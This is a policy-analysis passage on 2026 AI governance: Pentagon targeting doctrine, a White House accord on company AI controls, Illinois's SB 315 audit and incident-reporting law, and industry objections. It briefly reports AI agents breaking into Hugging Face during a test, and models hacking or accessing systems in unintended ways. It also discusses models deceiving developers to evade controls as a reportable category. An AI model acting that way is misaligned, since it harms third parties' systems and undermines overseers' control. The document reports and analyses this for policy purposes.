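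In April the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine without disclosing it publicly, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The revision anticipates a move from systems in which a human starts each action to systems in which AI starts actions while a human monitors. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements could be true, because the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing current practice.

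### The White House accord

The other American rules concern how AI companies govern themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control each company agreed to set up: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of directors that receives reports from the other three.

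As part of the first layer, the companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all broken that standard within the previous few months.

OpenAI already had a safety committee with stronger powers than the accord requires. The accord's committees must oversee the controls and make sure problems get fixed, but the published wording doesn't give them the power to halt a release. The accord could change more at Google, whose review councils are made up of insiders.

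The accord creates no legal duty and applies only to the companies that signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor and negotiate what the auditor may see. OpenAI and Apollo were arguing about that access by December.

The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could solve this problem but carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits against AI companies, alleging that they coordinated the pace of development. The accord says only that it may make sense to put its steps into law over time. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of those steps.

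### Illinois's audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and pay an independent auditor to check each year whether they follow it.

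Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* explains that the law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The framework must cover models the company uses internally as well as those it sells. Covering internal models matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

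It is doubtful whether the Illinois law would have required OpenAI to report that breach. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* gives two examples of a reportable incident. One is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and the damage to Hugging Face seems to have been far below the threshold for that. The other is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only outside a controlled test. OpenAI could argue that the agents were in a test, and a prosecutor could reply that the test was no longer controlled. Developers must report a reportable incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger.

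Law firms differ on when this duty starts. Wilson Sonsini writes that most provisions take effect in January 2027, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists January 2028 for incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

The audit is limited because a company could follow its framework perfectly and still release something risky, as Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told WTOP News in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so the Illinois law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. But the law prohibits false statements about compliance, so a company could no longer keep a promise on its website while quietly ignoring it.

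Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's law. The maximum penalty of $3 million for a repeat violation is less than 0.01% of OpenAI's annual revenue of more than $40 billion. A European fine of 3% of revenue would be about $1.2 billion for the same company. The Illinois fine is unlikely to deter a company of that size, so the state will have to rely mostly on the embarrassment of a bad audit.

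### Objections from industry

TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that Illinois would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certifications. This is a fair criticism of a law that requires auditors to judge whether a safety framework is working. It is less persuasive when the framework commits the company to something specific, such as monitoring every cybersecurity test, because an auditor can check that against the logs. The audits also don't start until 2028, and California passed laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors.

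Waiting for better standards can also delay safeguards. The EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months to wait for such standards. During that time, a supplier can install an AI safety component in a waterworks without meeting those requirements.

Large developers also worried that each state would write different rules. OpenAI and Anthropic still supported the Illinois bill. OpenAI told legislators that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could in effect create a national approach if they aligned their rules. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 40% of the American AI market. The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers, so the companies cannot be sure that this approach will last.

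Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. A hypothetical $5 million annual audit would cost a developer just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold 1% of its revenue, and OpenAI about 0.01%. Such costs can protect market leaders from smaller competitors, which may be one reason the leaders supported the bill. Illinois reduces the problem by exempting developers below the threshold from the audit. The AI Act has no such exemption for suppliers of water controllers. If compliance cost €300,000, a supplier with 30 customers could recover it by charging each €10,000, but a startup with one customer probably could not.

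These laws also cover foreign companies that sell in the same market, which weakens the objection that they favor foreign competitors. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in the state. But Illinois would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no American office, and it cannot recall a free model that users have already downloaded. A European supplier may also lose sales in countries where its rivals don't have to follow EU rules.

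The objection is strongest for weapons, because American rules don't bind enemies. The new targeting doctrine says that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A soldier who needed ten seconds to approve each shot might lose to a rival army that could react in one. The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, but it doesn't provide the ethical guidelines it calls for.

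The senior review takes time before development and before fielding, but it doesn't slow a weapon down in battle, and the waiver already allows for emergencies. Gallego's concern for American troops is also a military argument, because a drone that hasn't been fully tested may attack its own side. A review that catches such a fault is worth having even if the enemy doesn't review its weapons.
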